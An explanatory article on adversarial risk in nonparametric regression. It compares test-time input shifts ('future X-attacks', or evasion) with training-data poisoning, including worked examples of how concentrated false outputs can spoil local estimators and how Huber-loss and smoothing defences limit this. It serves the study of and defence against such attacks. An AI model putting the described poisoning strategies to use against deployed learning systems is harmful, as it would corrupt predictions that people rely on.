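# Adversarial risk under future X-attacks and training-time data poisoning: how the threat models differ

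## At which points can an attacker interfere with a learning system?

A supervised learning system works in two phases. First, a learning method fits a model to past examples, which pair inputs with known outputs. Then someone applies the fitted model to new inputs whose outputs are unknown. An attacker can interfere with either phase. Data poisoning alters the examples before the model is fitted. A future X-attack shifts an input after the model is fitted, so that the model receives X′ in place of X, but leaves the examples unchanged. Computer security researchers mostly call this evasion. Both attacks lead to wrong predictions, and researchers call both "adversarial".

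A threat model specifies what an attacker can change, when, by how much, with what knowledge and to what end. Adversarial risk is the expected error under the worst change that a given threat model allows. Comparing this risk between future X-attacks and training-time data poisoning requires a setting in which both have exact definitions, such as nonparametric regression.

### Regression without an attacker

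Regression means predicting a number. Take a website that estimates the sale price of a flat from its floor area. The input X is the area and the output Y is the price. If the site also used the flat's age and its distance from the nearest station, X would have d = 3 coordinates instead of one. The model is

Y = f*(X) + ξ.

Here f*(x), the regression function, is the average price of flats with input x. The noise ξ has mean zero and reflects the fact that two flats of equal size rarely sell for the same price. "Nonparametric" means that the learner assumes f* is reasonably smooth but doesn't assume a formula for it, such as a straight line. A learning method uses a sample of n independent pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (Xₙ, Yₙ) to produce a function f̂, the estimator.

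The usual yardstick for f̂ is the standard L2 risk,

R(f̂, f*) = E[f̂(X) − f*(X)]².

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, take this expectation over both the training sample and a fresh input X. The formula compares f̂(X) with f*(X) rather than with the price a particular flat sells for, so noise in a future sale does not add to the estimator's error. It evaluates both functions at the same, unaltered X.

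The simplest estimator is a local average. To price a flat of 70 square metres, the site averages the prices of all past sales of flats within h square metres of 70. The distance h is called the bandwidth. If the window is narrow, it holds too few sales for the noise in their prices to average out. Widening it adds sales, but some are of flats quite unlike the one in question, which moves the average away from f*(70).

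Suppose the input is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, n = 10,000 training inputs are spread evenly over that interval, the noise has variance 1, and f* never changes by more than its input does. With a bandwidth of h = 0.005, the window holds about 100 points, so the noise contributes 1/100 = 0.01 to the squared error. The mismatch between neighbours contributes at most h² = 0.000025. With h = 0.2, the window holds about 4,000 points, so the noise contributes only 0.00025, but the mismatch may contribute up to 0.04. With an intermediate bandwidth of about 0.046, the window holds about 930 points, the noise contributes about 0.0011, and the mismatch contributes at most 0.0022.

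### Smoothness and the best possible rate

The supposition that f* changes by no more than the distance moved is a smoothness condition, and some such condition is unavoidable: if f* could jump anywhere, sales of similar flats would be no guide to the price of this one. The standard family of conditions is Hölder smoothness, with an exponent β and a constant L. For β up to 1 it requires

|f*(x) − f*(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖^β for all x and z.

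The main case is β = 1, the Lipschitz condition, under which the change in f* between two points is at most L times the distance between them. For β above 1, f* must have bounded derivatives up to order k, the largest integer strictly below β, and the derivatives of order k must satisfy the inequality with exponent β − k. A larger β means a smoother function, which is easier to estimate.

How well can any method do? The minimax approach fixes a class of functions, finds for each estimator the function in the class on which its risk is highest, and then looks for the estimator whose highest risk is lowest. For Hölder functions on the cube [0,1]^d this minimax risk falls with the sample size at the rate

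n^(−2β/(2β+d)),

up to constant factors. Statisticians have known results of this kind since the early 1980s. They usually assume that the density of the inputs lies between two positive constants, so that every part of the cube receives its share of training points, and that large noise values are rare (a Gaussian or "sub-Gaussian" distribution).

When β = 1, we can derive the exponent from the local average. The squared mismatch is of order h². A window of radius h in d dimensions holds about nh^d points, so the noise contributes about 1/(nh^d). The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(2+d)), which makes each n^(−2/(2+d)), the minimax rate. The harder half of the theorem is that no other method improves on this order over the whole class.

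For β = 1, d = 1 and n = 10,000, the rate gives about 0.0022. This is only an order of magnitude, because the constants depend on L and on the noise. The dimension matters far more than the constants. With d = 10, the same sample size gives about 0.22, and the learner would need 10^16 samples to return to 0.0022. An attacker can only add to this baseline, because the attacker always has the option of changing nothing.

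### The timeline of a learning system

A learning system has four stages between the first training example and the prediction, and an attacker can interfere differently at each. The table follows the taxonomy of attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2.

| Stage | What happens | What an attacker can do | Name |
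|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The learner gathers n pairs of inputs and outputs | Insert or modify up to m training samples | Data poisoning |
| Fitting | A learning method turns the sample into f̂ | Take control of the model's parameters or tamper with the source code | Model poisoning, in the case of the parameters |
| Deployment | The operator puts the finished f̂ into service | Send queries to extract private information or to slow the service down | Privacy and energy-latency attacks |
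| New input | A fresh X arrives and f̂ returns a prediction | Replace X with a nearby X′ | Future X-attack, or evasion |

Poisoning can affect everyday systems such as spam filters, which learn from messages that users have received. Anyone can send those messages. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker with influence over only 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless, and that a more focused attack could stop a victim from receiving particular emails. The attacker did not have to alter the victim's later mail, because the poisoned filter misclassified ordinary messages.

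The familiar example of a future X-attack is a traffic sign with a sticker on it. The network was trained on clean photographs and recognizes ordinary signs well, but it misclassifies this one. Peng and Yang (2025) use this example in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* and note that a change in the camera's distance or angle can have a similar effect without an attacker.

Either attack could affect the website with the flats. Someone might enter invented sales into its records, which would distort f̂ for every later visitor whose flat resembles the invented ones. Or a seller might type 75 square metres for a flat of 70. This leaves the records and f̂ intact, but the site computes f̂(75), while the average price for a 70-square-metre flat is still f*(70). The adversarial L2 risk measures this mismatch by comparing f̂ at the shifted input with f* at the original one.

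A poisoner acts before the learner does, so the learner can still respond, for instance with a method that gives little weight to outlying samples. In a future X-attack, the attacker acts after the estimator is fixed and can search near X for the point where the estimator's error is largest. The learner's only defence is to choose beforehand an estimator with no such weak points nearby. This choice includes the bandwidth. Peng and Yang find that the usual bandwidth for their estimator works well against small shifts in X but needs adjusting for larger ones.

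Real systems do not always separate training from use. Many operators retrain their models on inputs that arrive during use, so today's input becomes part of tomorrow's training set. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) lists such retrained classifiers among the natural targets for poisoning. For any single training run, though, it is still clear which data came before it and which inputs come after.

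### How researchers came to separate the two threats

In *Can machine learning be secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) proposed a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, motivated by intrusion detection and spam filtering. It classifies attacks partly by the attacker's influence: causative attacks alter the training process through the training data, while exploratory attacks probe or exploit the trained system without affecting its training. The exploratory class includes evasion as well as attacks that aim only to learn something about the model.

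*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) uses those two categories and places its attack in the causative one. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. The attack injects constructed samples into the training set to make the machine misclassify as many later samples as possible. The 2014 follow-up adds the assumption that the attacker does not manipulate the test data, which matters for comparing the threat models. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms.

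A year later Biggio and a partly different group published the counterpart, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently reached a similar method, published as a preprint in 2013 and at a conference in 2014. Vassilev and colleagues describe both. Both groups assumed that the attacker could inspect the whole model, and used the model's gradients to find a harmful change to the input. Biggio's group studied classifiers that separate malicious from benign samples, and searched for inputs that the model would most confidently accept as benign. Szegedy's group searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a deep neural network assign it to a class of the attacker's choosing, and coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered input. The regression papers instead fix the largest permitted shift and examine how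 much error it can cause.

Evasion also has earlier roots, in attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. Vassilev and colleagues trace it back further, to a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. That paper seems misplaced under evasion, because Kearns and Li studied malicious errors in training examples, which would count as poisoning today.

### The current NIST classification

The 2025 edition of AI 100-2 sorts attacks by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Regression falls under predictive systems.

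Attackers of predictive systems aim to disrupt the service (an availability breakdown), make it produce wrong outputs that suit them (an integrity violation), or extract private information. Poisoning can serve either of the first two goals, by degrading the model for everyone or by spoiling its output on a few chosen inputs. Vassilev and colleagues classify evasion as an integrity violation.

The threats differ most clearly in the capabilities they require. Data poisoning requires "training data control", and evasion by perturbing inputs requires "testing data control". The "label limit" applies to poisoners who can alter a training input but not its label. Only backdoor attacks, which plant a pattern during training and later use the same pattern as a trigger, require control over both training and test data.

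Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box attacks, in which the attacker fully knows the training data and the model, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. The future X-attack in the regression papers is in effect a white-box attack, because the adversarial risk is evaluated at the worst point in the neighbourhood, and an attacker cannot be sure of finding that point without knowing f̂. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box assumptions are very strong, but defend them as a way to test a system against the worst case, which is also the purpose of a minimax theorem.

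NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2025 edition on 9 November 2026, as Special Publication 2400-102, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, which carry out actions on a user's behalf, and still classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition remains the latest final version until NIST completes the draft.

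### The phrase "future X-attack"

The term "future X-attack" comes from a series of papers by Jingfu Peng and Yuhong Yang, statisticians at Tsinghua University. In statistics, X usually denotes the input, and a "future" X is one that arrives after the model is fitted. The earliest paper in the series, *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (Peng and Yang, 2025), first appeared in 2024. It considers an adversary who can change the inputs to a trained model but cannot interfere with its training, and it describes the ordinary case as one of "unperturbed future X values". *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* formally defines a future X-attack as a rule that assigns to every input x a set of inputs the adversary may substitute for it, and contrasts it with attacks on the training data. The 2026 paper on interpolation uses the phrase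 throughout.

Future X-attacks overlap largely but not completely with evasion. In the NIST taxonomy, an attacker carries out evasion, typically to push a sample into another class. A future X-attack targets a regression function, which has no classes, so the harm is measured by the size of the error. The definition also doesn't require a deliberate attacker. Peng and Yang count bad weather that makes traffic signs harder to read as a case of nature acting as the adversary, and their bounds hold whether the shift is deliberate or accidental.

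A search for the "adversarial robustness" of regression turns up work on both threats. Peng and Yang use the term for shifted inputs in the title of their 2026 paper, while Lifeng Lai and Erhan Bayraktar use it in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators* (2020) for attacks that modify the data used to compute the estimator. The quickest way to tell the threats apart is to check how the paper limits the attacker. A cap on the number or share of altered samples points to poisoning, and a radius or a set around each new input points to a future X-attack. The symbols don't help, because q is the number of altered samples in some of the poisoning literature, the radius of the shift in Peng and Yang's earliest paper, and the power to which they raise the error in their next one.

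## What is the adversarial L2 risk over a neighbourhood of radius r?

The adversarial L2 risk measures how far an estimator's output can end up from the true average when an attacker may move each new input by up to r. For an estimator f̂ and a regression function f*, Peng and Yang define it as

R_r(f̂, f*) = E sup [f̂(X′) − f*(X)]²,

where the supremum runs over all X′ in 𝒳 ∩ B_p(X, r). Here 𝒳 is the input space, usually the cube [0,1]^d, and B_p(X, r) is the ball of radius r around X. The supremum is the largest squared error over that set, or the value the error approaches if it never quite reaches a largest one.

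### The parts of the definition

The subscript p specifies the distance measure. With p = 2, the ordinary Euclidean distance, the ball is round. With p = ∞, it is a cube, and the attacker may move every coordinate by up to r at once. With p = 1, the sizes of the shifts in all coordinates may add up to at most r. In one dimension, all three are the same interval, from X − r to X + r. In higher dimensions, the cube contains the round ball, so the same r allows more harm under p = ∞. With 100 coordinates, the corners of the cube are at a Euclidean distance of 10r from its centre.

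A single radius makes sense only if the coordinates share a scale, which floor area and building age do not. In an experiment on cars' fuel consumption, Peng and Yang rescaled the continuous inputs to the range from 0 to 1 and used p = ∞. A radius of 0.1 then let the attacker change a car's weight and horsepower at the same time, each by up to a tenth of its range.

The restriction to 𝒳 matters near the edge of 𝒳. If floor area runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling, an attacker with r = 0.05 can move an input of 0.02 anywhere between 0 and 0.07, but not to −0.03. Without the restriction, the risk would include errors at inputs that never occur, where the learner has no training data and a fitted curve can take absurd values.

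The supremum is inside the expectation, so the attacker can choose X′ to exploit any random error in the fitted function and can shift each X in a different direction. If the supremum were outside, the attacker would have to use the same shift for every input, and the risk could be no larger.

The expectation then averages over X and over the training sample. Because it averages over X, a point with large error counts in proportion to the share of inputs from which an attacker can reach it. For example, a squared error of 4 within reach of 1% of inputs adds 0.04 to the risk. It also averages over training samples, so R_r describes the learning method, and a particular fitted function may have lower or higher risk.

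At r = 0 the ball contains only X, so X′ = X and R_0 is the standard L2 risk. The risk never falls as r grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one with the same centre, so the largest error over it is at least as large. On the unit cube with Euclidean distance, the risk stops rising by r = √d, the length of the diagonal, because every ball then covers the whole cube.

The target stays at f*(X) because the definition assumes that the shift changes the model's input but not the flat itself. If the seller who typed 75 square metres for a flat of 70 had really built a five-square-metre extension, the average price would be f*(75), and the new input would not be an attack. Comparing f̂(X′) with f*(X′) would measure only how accurate f̂ is near X, and would give the true function a risk of 0 at every radius.

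### Splitting the harm into inaccuracy and local variation

Fix an input x, and let u be the largest value of f̂ over the ball around x and l the smallest. The value of f̂ furthest from f*(x) must be one of these two, so

sup |f̂(x′) − f*(x)| = max(u − f*(x), f*(x) − l).

The larger of two numbers a and b is half their sum plus half the distance between them, (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2. With a = u − f*(x) and b = f*(x) − l, the sum is u − l and the difference is u + l − 2f*(x). This gives

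sup |f̂(x′) − f*(x)| = |f*(x) − (u + l)/2| + (u − l)/2.

The worst error at x equals the distance from f*(x) to the midpoint of f̂'s range over the ball, plus half the width of that range. The first term reflects inaccuracy, and the second reflects how much f̂ varies locally. Peng and Yang use this identity in their proofs.

Suppose flats of 70 square metres sell for €350,000 on average, and the site's estimates for areas between 65 and 75 square metres run from €330,000 to €390,000. The midpoint of the estimates is €360,000, which is €10,000 above the average price, and half their range is €30,000. The worst error is the sum of these two amounts, €40,000. A seller causes it by entering the area for which the site estimates €390,000. The worst error is the same whatever the value of f̂(70) within this range, even if it is exactly €350,000.

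The half-range depends only on f̂, so the operator can calculate it without knowing f*. The average of its square over new inputs is a lower bound on the fitted model's adversarial risk, however accurate the model is. If the operator quoted the same price for every flat, the half-range would be zero and false floor areas would have no effect, but most of the prices would be badly wrong.

### What the attacker must know

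To find the worst X′, the attacker needs to know f̂ throughout the ball and the value f*(X), but not the future output Y. The reason is that, for any candidate x′, the expected squared prediction error given X = x is

E[(f̂(x′) − Y)² | X = x] = [f̂(x′) − f*(x)]² + Var(ξ | X = x).

The noise variance is the same for every x′, so the shift that maximises the expected prediction error also maximises the distance from f*(x). Peng and Yang consider it realistic to assume that the attacker doesn't know Y, since often neither side knows it at the time of the attack. For example, a seller fills in the form before the flat sells. If the attacker sees Y first, a different risk applies, which Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020) call the "adversarial prediction risk" in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*.

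The assumption that the attacker knows f* is harder to justify, because f* is what the learner is trying to estimate. Peng and Yang reply that an attacker with additional data could train a separate model and use its estimate of f*. For an attacker without such data, they treat R_r as a measure of robustness that describes the worst possible degradation.

The identity shows that the attacker needs to know only whether f*(x) lies above or below the midpoint of f̂'s range in the ball. The worst shift leads to the highest value of f̂ in the ball if f*(x) lies below the midpoint, and to the lowest if it lies above. An attacker who knows f̂ but nothing about f* can choose between the two at random with equal probability. If a is the distance from f*(x) to the midpoint and s is half the range, this attacker's expected squared error is a² + s², which is always at least half the maximum of (a + s)².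 For the flat of 70 square metres, choosing at random causes a root-mean-square error of about €31,600 instead of €40,000.

Not knowing f̂ can weaken an attack much more, and an accidental shift isn't chosen to cause harm. R_r is therefore an upper bound on the expected harm from shifts of size at most r, not a prediction of the harm that a particular attacker or an accidental shift, such as bad weather, will cause.

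### A worked case: straight lines

Linear regression gives the risk a simple formula. Let f*(x) = bx and f̂(x) = b̂x, and let X have a standard normal distribution, so that the input space is the whole line and the ball never meets an edge. Over the interval from X − r to X + r, the midpoint of f̂'s range is b̂X and half the range is r|b̂|. By the identity,

R_r = E(|(b̂ − b)X| + r|b̂|)² = (b̂ − b)² + 2√(2/π) · r|b̂||b̂ − b| + r²b̂².

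The constant √(2/π), about 0.798, is the average of |X|. The table gives the risk of several slopes when the true slope is b = 2.

| Fitted slope b̂ | Standard risk (r = 0) | Risk at r = 0.1 | Risk at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.01 | 0.088 | 4.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 0.01 | 0.076 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 3.60 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

An attack of radius 0.1 raises the risk of the slope 2.1 from 0.01 to about 0.088. The slope error contributes 0.01, and the local variation of the line contributes 0.044. The remaining 0.034 comes from the product of the two, because the attacker sees X and can always push the output further in the direction of its existing error. An attacker who had to use the same shift of 0.1 for every X could not do this, and the risk would be only 0.054. If the shift were a random measurement error, spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the expected squared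 error would be about 0.025.

Even the true slope has a risk of 0.04 at r = 0.1, because f* changes by 0.2 over that distance. The slopes 1.9 and 2.1 are equally accurate on clean inputs, but 1.9 has lower adversarial risk because its predictions change less when an attacker shifts the input.

At r = 1, using half the true slope lowers the risk from 4 to 3.60. Xing and colleagues worked out when such shrinking lowers the risk for any number of normally distributed inputs and Euclidean shifts. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the true coefficients minimise the adversarial risk up to r = √(2/π), about 0.80. For larger r the best linear rule has smaller coefficients, and from r = √(π/2), about 1.25, they are all zero.

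The lower threshold follows from the one-dimensional formula. Reducing the slope from b = 2 by a small amount ε adds about 4 × 0.798 × rε to the risk through the product of slope error and variation, and removes about 4r²ε because the line is flatter. Reducing the slope therefore lowers the risk once r exceeds 0.798.

*Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) extends the formula to any norm, with the half-range equal to r times the dual norm of the coefficients. The dual norm is the ordinary length of the coefficient vector for Euclidean shifts and the sum of the coefficients' absolute values for p = ∞. For example, suppose a learner has exactly estimated the coefficients of 100 uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 1 and a true coefficient of 0.1. At r = 0.1 the risk is 0.01 under Euclidean shifts but 1 under p = ∞. Since f*(X) has a variance of 1 here, an estimator that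 always predicts zero would do just as well under p = ∞. The radius is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength unless the norm and the dimension are also known.

### The risk of the true function

For other functions the supremum rarely has a formula, so researchers approximate it numerically. In one simulation, Peng and Yang drew X uniformly between −2 and 2 and set f*(x) = x³ − x. To 80 noisy observations they fitted local polynomials, which use a low-degree polynomial in each window instead of an average. For each of 100 test inputs, they searched a dense grid of nearby points for the largest squared error. The median loss over 100 repetitions rose from 0.072 without an attack to 0.158 at r = 0.05. By a direct calculation, f* itself would have a loss of roughly 0.06 at that radius, because it is steep near the ends of the interval. On the car data, f* was unknown, so Peng and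 Yang used the observed Y instead, which adds noise to those figures.

Knowing f* thus does not bring the adversarial risk to zero, and f* may not be the best function to use. Suppose X is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and f* jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5. With r = 0.1, an attacker can move any X within 0.1 of the jump across it and cause an error of 1. A fifth of inputs are this close, so the risk of f* is 0.2. Another rule returns 0.5 for every received input between 0.4 and 0.6 and agrees with f* elsewhere. The attacker can now cause an error for any X between 0.3 and 0.7, but that error is at most 0.5, or 0.25 when squared. The risk is therefore 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, half that of f*.

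This rule predicts the midpoint of f*'s range over the neighbourhood of x′, which minimises the largest possible error when all that is known is that the original input lies within r of x′. In *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, Peng and Yang prove that this rule is the best possible when harm is measured by the largest error over all inputs. The remaining error is half the largest range of f* over any neighbourhood. If f* changes by at most L times the distance moved, this error is at most Lr and vanishes as r shrinks, but at a jump it stays the same however small r becomes.

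### Why a small standard risk guarantees nothing

An estimator can have a standard risk of zero and still fail under an extremely small shift. Peng and Yang show this with one input distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, f* = 0 everywhere, and a radius of r = exp(−n). Their estimator f̂ is also 0, except at about exp(n) equally spaced points, where it equals 1. A new X has probability zero of landing on one of these points, so the standard risk is 0. But every X is within distance r of one, so the attacker can move X there, which makes both the error and the adversarial risk 1. For n = 10, this takes 22,027 points and a radius of about 0.000045. If f̂ were 1,000 at those points, the adversarial risk would be a million and the standard risk would still be 0.

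The example is artificial, since no ordinary learning method produces isolated wrong values, and anyone who knew of them could remove them without changing the standard risk. But a continuous function can have the same problem. Suppose the isolated points are replaced by 100 evenly spaced triangular spikes of height 1, each falling to 0 at a distance of 0.000001 on either side of its peak. The standard risk is then about 0.00007. An attacker with r = 0.001 can reach a peak from a fifth of all inputs, so the adversarial risk is about 0.2. Once r reaches 0.005, the attacker can reach a peak from every input, and the risk is 1. A random shift of the same size would almost always miss the spikes and leave the expected squared error near 0.00007.

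Estimators proposed for good reasons can behave like this. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study one based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a formula that approximates the training of very wide neural networks. Moritz Haas and colleagues showed in 2023 how to add a narrow spike to such a kernel so that the estimator can fit every noisy training output and still converge to f* in standard L2 risk. In Hou and colleagues' version, the spike has width of order n^(−3/d), which is one millionth for n = 100 and d = 1.

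If nr^d grows without limit, the adversarial risk of this estimator is provably at least of order log(nr^d) after long enough training. The quantity nr^d is proportional to the expected number of training inputs in a ball of radius r. The adversarial risk therefore tends to infinity while the standard risk tends to zero. The proof assumes Gaussian noise and a bounded f*, which are not unusual assumptions.

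The standard risk averages the squared error over single points, so errors on very small sets can have little effect on it. The adversarial risk instead uses, for each X, the largest error the attacker can reach from X. To keep the adversarial risk small, a learner has to control the largest error in each neighbourhood as well as the average error.

### Other perturbation sets and other powers

A ball allows shifts in every direction, but a real attacker may have fewer options. In that case, the general set A(x) from Peng and Yang's definition of a future X-attack replaces the ball. This set must lie within the input space and, in their theorems, contain x. The radius r is the greatest distance, over all x, between x and a point in A(x). The midpoint-and-range identity still holds, with u and l as the upper and lower extremes of f̂ over A(x).

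If a seller would overstate the floor area but never understate it, the neighbourhood is the one-sided set from x to x + r. In the linear example with r = 0.1, this restriction lowers the risk of the slope 2.1 from 0.088 to about 0.057. The risk of the true slope stays at 0.04 because a shift of the same size in either direction produces the same squared error.

The set may also vary from one input to another, have a lower dimension than the input space, or consist of separate pieces. For their lower bounds, Peng and Yang require only that all the sets share some direction in which the attacker can move x by an amount proportional to r, except where the edge of the input space prevents this. Their first paper required the same set of shifts at every input. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) also uses a restricted ball, the Euclidean ball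 within the cube, for classification, where a small shift can flip the predicted label.

The adversarial L_q risk replaces the square in the definition with a power q of at least 1. With q = 1, the risk is the average worst error in the units of Y, which is about 0.29 for the slope 2.1 at r = 0.1. Higher powers give more weight to rare, large errors. With q = ∞, the risk is the largest error over all inputs and all permitted shifts, averaged only over training samples. Under this measure, the estimator with the isolated wrong points has a risk of 1 even at r = 0, without any attack.

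## What changes when the attacker alters the training data instead?

The risk under data poisoning looks much like the adversarial L2 risk, but its supremum runs over altered training samples instead of shifted inputs.

### The poisoning risk

Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, keep the model Y = f*(X) + ξ and let the attacker give arbitrary values to up to m of the n training outputs. The training inputs stay as they are. Let S be the clean sample, S̃ a version of it in which at most m outputs differ, and f̂_S̃ the function that the learner's method produces from S̃. The poisoning risk is then

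P_m(f̂, f*) = E_S sup_S̃ E_X [f̂_S̃(X) − f*(X)]².

In the same notation, the adversarial L2 risk is

R_r(f̂, f*) = E_S E_X sup_X′ [f̂_S(X′) − f*(X)]².

Like R_r, P_m equals the standard L2 risk when the attacker has no budget and never falls as the budget grows. But someone who already knew the true function f* could ignore the sample and have a poisoning risk of zero for every m. Poisoning harms only what the learner takes from the data, whereas a future X-attack can also exploit the shape of f*.

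| | Future X-attack | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | The new input: X becomes X′ | Up to m training outputs |
| When | After fitting, separately for each new input | Before fitting, once for all new inputs |
| Who moves last | The attacker | The learner, whose method runs on the altered sample |
| Budget | A distance r per input, with no cap on the number of inputs | A count m, with no cap on the size of a change |
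| What the attacker knows | f̂, f* and the current X, but not its future Y | f*, the whole clean sample and the learner's method, but not the future X |
| What stays clean | The training sample, and therefore f̂ | The training inputs, the other n − m outputs and every new input |

The poisoner's budget, m, and the future X-attacker's budget, r, can't be converted into each other. An invented sale price uses one unit of m whether it is €360,000 or €1 billion. A future X-attacker can shift every input that arrives, but none by more than r.

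In Zhao and Wan's model, the poisoner sees f*, every training input, every noise value and the learner's algorithm, so it can work out in advance which f̂ any alteration would produce. But the learner's algorithm runs after the attack, on a sample with at least n − m honest outputs, which are evidence against the false ones. The learner has no such evidence against a shifted input in a future X-attack. When a seller types 75 square metres, for example, the website has no honest figure for the same flat's area to compare it with.

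### One attack for all inputs, or one for each

In P_m the supremum is outside the average over X, so the attacker must choose a single alteration of the sample for all future inputs. The attacker can tailor the shift to each X in R_r, where the supremum is inside the average.

The average error can depend heavily on whether the poisoner acts before or after seeing X. Suppose inputs fall evenly into 100 districts, and a poisoner can spoil the estimates in only one, raising the squared error there from 0 to 1. The average squared error over all inputs is then 0.01. If the poisoner could choose a new alteration after seeing each X, and always spoiled the district that X came from, the average would be 1. The 0.01 figure applies to a model that the learner trains once and then uses for everybody, while the figure of 1 would apply if the poisoner knew in advance which input matters.

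Zhao and Wan print the second form but use the first in their proof. Their definition is the expectation of the supremum, over attack strategies, of (f̂(X) − f*(X))², where X is a random test input. Read literally, this allows a different attack for every X. To bound the part of the error that the attacker causes, however, the proof replaces this expression with the supremum of an integral over all x, which is valid only if the same alteration of the training data is used for every input. Their rates also fit only the first form, as a later calculation confirms.

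### How one false output moves a local average

If the website's window around 70 square metres holds 20 sales and an attacker raises one of the prices by 100 thousand euros, the local average rises by 100/20 = 5 thousand euros. The estimate for every other flat whose window contains that sale also rises. Since the attacker may choose any value, altering one sale can raise the estimate by any amount, so the poisoning risk of a plain local average is infinite even when m = 1.

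A learner who knows that f* lies between −M and M can clip the estimates to that range, which keeps the error finite, but the error can still be large. With 10,000 inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and a bandwidth of 0.05, an attacker can put an altered output in every window by changing only ten, at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. If each altered output is large enough, the clipped estimate equals M everywhere, even though 99.9% of the sample is unaltered.

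Two standard remedies do little better. The median-of-means method splits the sample into groups, computes an estimate from each and takes the median, but one altered output in each group can spoil every estimate. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest outputs. This works if the false outputs are thinly spread, but an attacker can concentrate them in one neighbourhood, so that their share there is far above the trimmed share but remains low in the whole sample. This makes nonparametric regression harder to protect than a model with a few parameters, which uses the whole sample to estimate each parameter.

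### Limiting the pull of each output

A local average is the value s that minimises the sum of squared differences (Yᵢ − s)² over the window. Squaring gives distant outputs a pull in proportion to their distance. Zhao and Wan replace the square with the Huber loss, which is

φ(u) = u² if |u| ≤ T, and 2T|u| − T² if |u| > T.

The estimate at x is the value s between −M and M that minimises the weighted sum of φ(Yᵢ − s) over the window. The loss φ grows quadratically up to the threshold T and linearly beyond it, so an output at distance T from the estimate pulls on it as hard as one at distance 1,000T.

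Suppose 19 correct records show flats of about 70 square metres selling for €350,000 each, a twentieth record falsely shows €450,000, and T is €20,000. The average is €355,000. The Huber estimate is €350,000 plus T/19, or about €351,050, because there the combined pull of the 19 correct records balances the pull of the false one, which is capped at T. If the attacker raises the false price to €450 million, the average rises to about €22.8 million and the Huber estimate does not change.

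With nine false sales among the 20, the Huber estimate is off by 9T/11, about €16,400. With eleven, the false sales are the majority, and the estimate jumps to within €16,400 of the false price. No loss function avoids this, because the data in the window isn't enough to determine which sales are genuine.

The local median also caps the influence of each output, but even without an attacker it differs from the average f*(x) when the noise is lopsided, as it is when a few flats sell for far more than expected. More data doesn't remove this gap. The quadratic part of the Huber loss avoids it if T is large enough to cover the noise in the unpoisoned outputs. The proof requires T to grow with ln n, but Zhao and Wan set it to 1 in their simulations.

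For Lipschitz f*, a density between two positive constants and noise with light (sub-exponential) tails, they bound the poisoning risk of this estimator by a constant times

T² · (m/n) · min(m/(nh^d), 1) + h² + 1/(nh^d).

The first term is the error the attacker adds, and the last two are the mismatch and the noise of the ordinary local average. The attacker's term depends on whether m false outputs are enough to fill a window, which holds about nh^d samples. If m is smaller than that, the best attack puts all m false outputs into one window. This moves the estimate there by about Tm/(nh^d), and squaring that shift and multiplying by the region's volume, h^d, gives T²m²/(n²h^d). If m is larger, the attacker can fully control the estimate in a region of volume m/n, where the squared error is of order T².

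In one or two dimensions, the attacker's share stays below the other two terms until m reaches roughly √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d above 2, the limit is about n^(d/(d+2)). Up to that point, the estimator converges as fast as it would on clean data. This result requires enough training inputs everywhere. If the density can come close to zero, the attacker can target regions where samples are scarce and a few poisoned ones form a local majority. The min(…) factor then drops out of the bound, and no useful guarantee remains for the largest error over all inputs.

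### Repairing a concentrated attack

Above that limit the Huber estimator is no longer good enough, and an example from Zhao and Wan shows why. They take n = 10,000, f*(x) = sin(2πx), standard normal noise and h = 0.05, so each window holds about 1,000 samples. With 500 false outputs, half near x = 0.25 and half near x = 0.75, at most about a quarter of the outputs in any window are false, and the estimate stays close to the true curve. With 2,000, most outputs near both points are false, and the estimated curve has a tall spike at each.

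A wider window would restore the majority of unaltered points. If h grows to about (m/n)^(1/(d+1)), the largest error over all inputs is as small as any method can make it, up to logarithmic factors. But the wider window also smooths the curve too much where the attacker changed nothing, so the average squared error stays too high.

The better repair uses the smoothness of f*. If prices change by at most €10,000 per additional square metre, an estimate that jumps by €500,000 between 70 and 71 square metres must be wrong, and the estimates for 65 and 75 square metres show roughly what it should be. Zhao and Wan therefore replace the initial estimate f̂₀ with the Lipschitz function g that minimises the total absolute difference ∫|f̂₀(x) − g(x)| dx.

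Using absolute rather than squared differences matters for tall spikes. A spike of height 10 and width 0.01 has an area of 0.1, but its squared height integrates to 1, so a least-squares projection would move further towards it.

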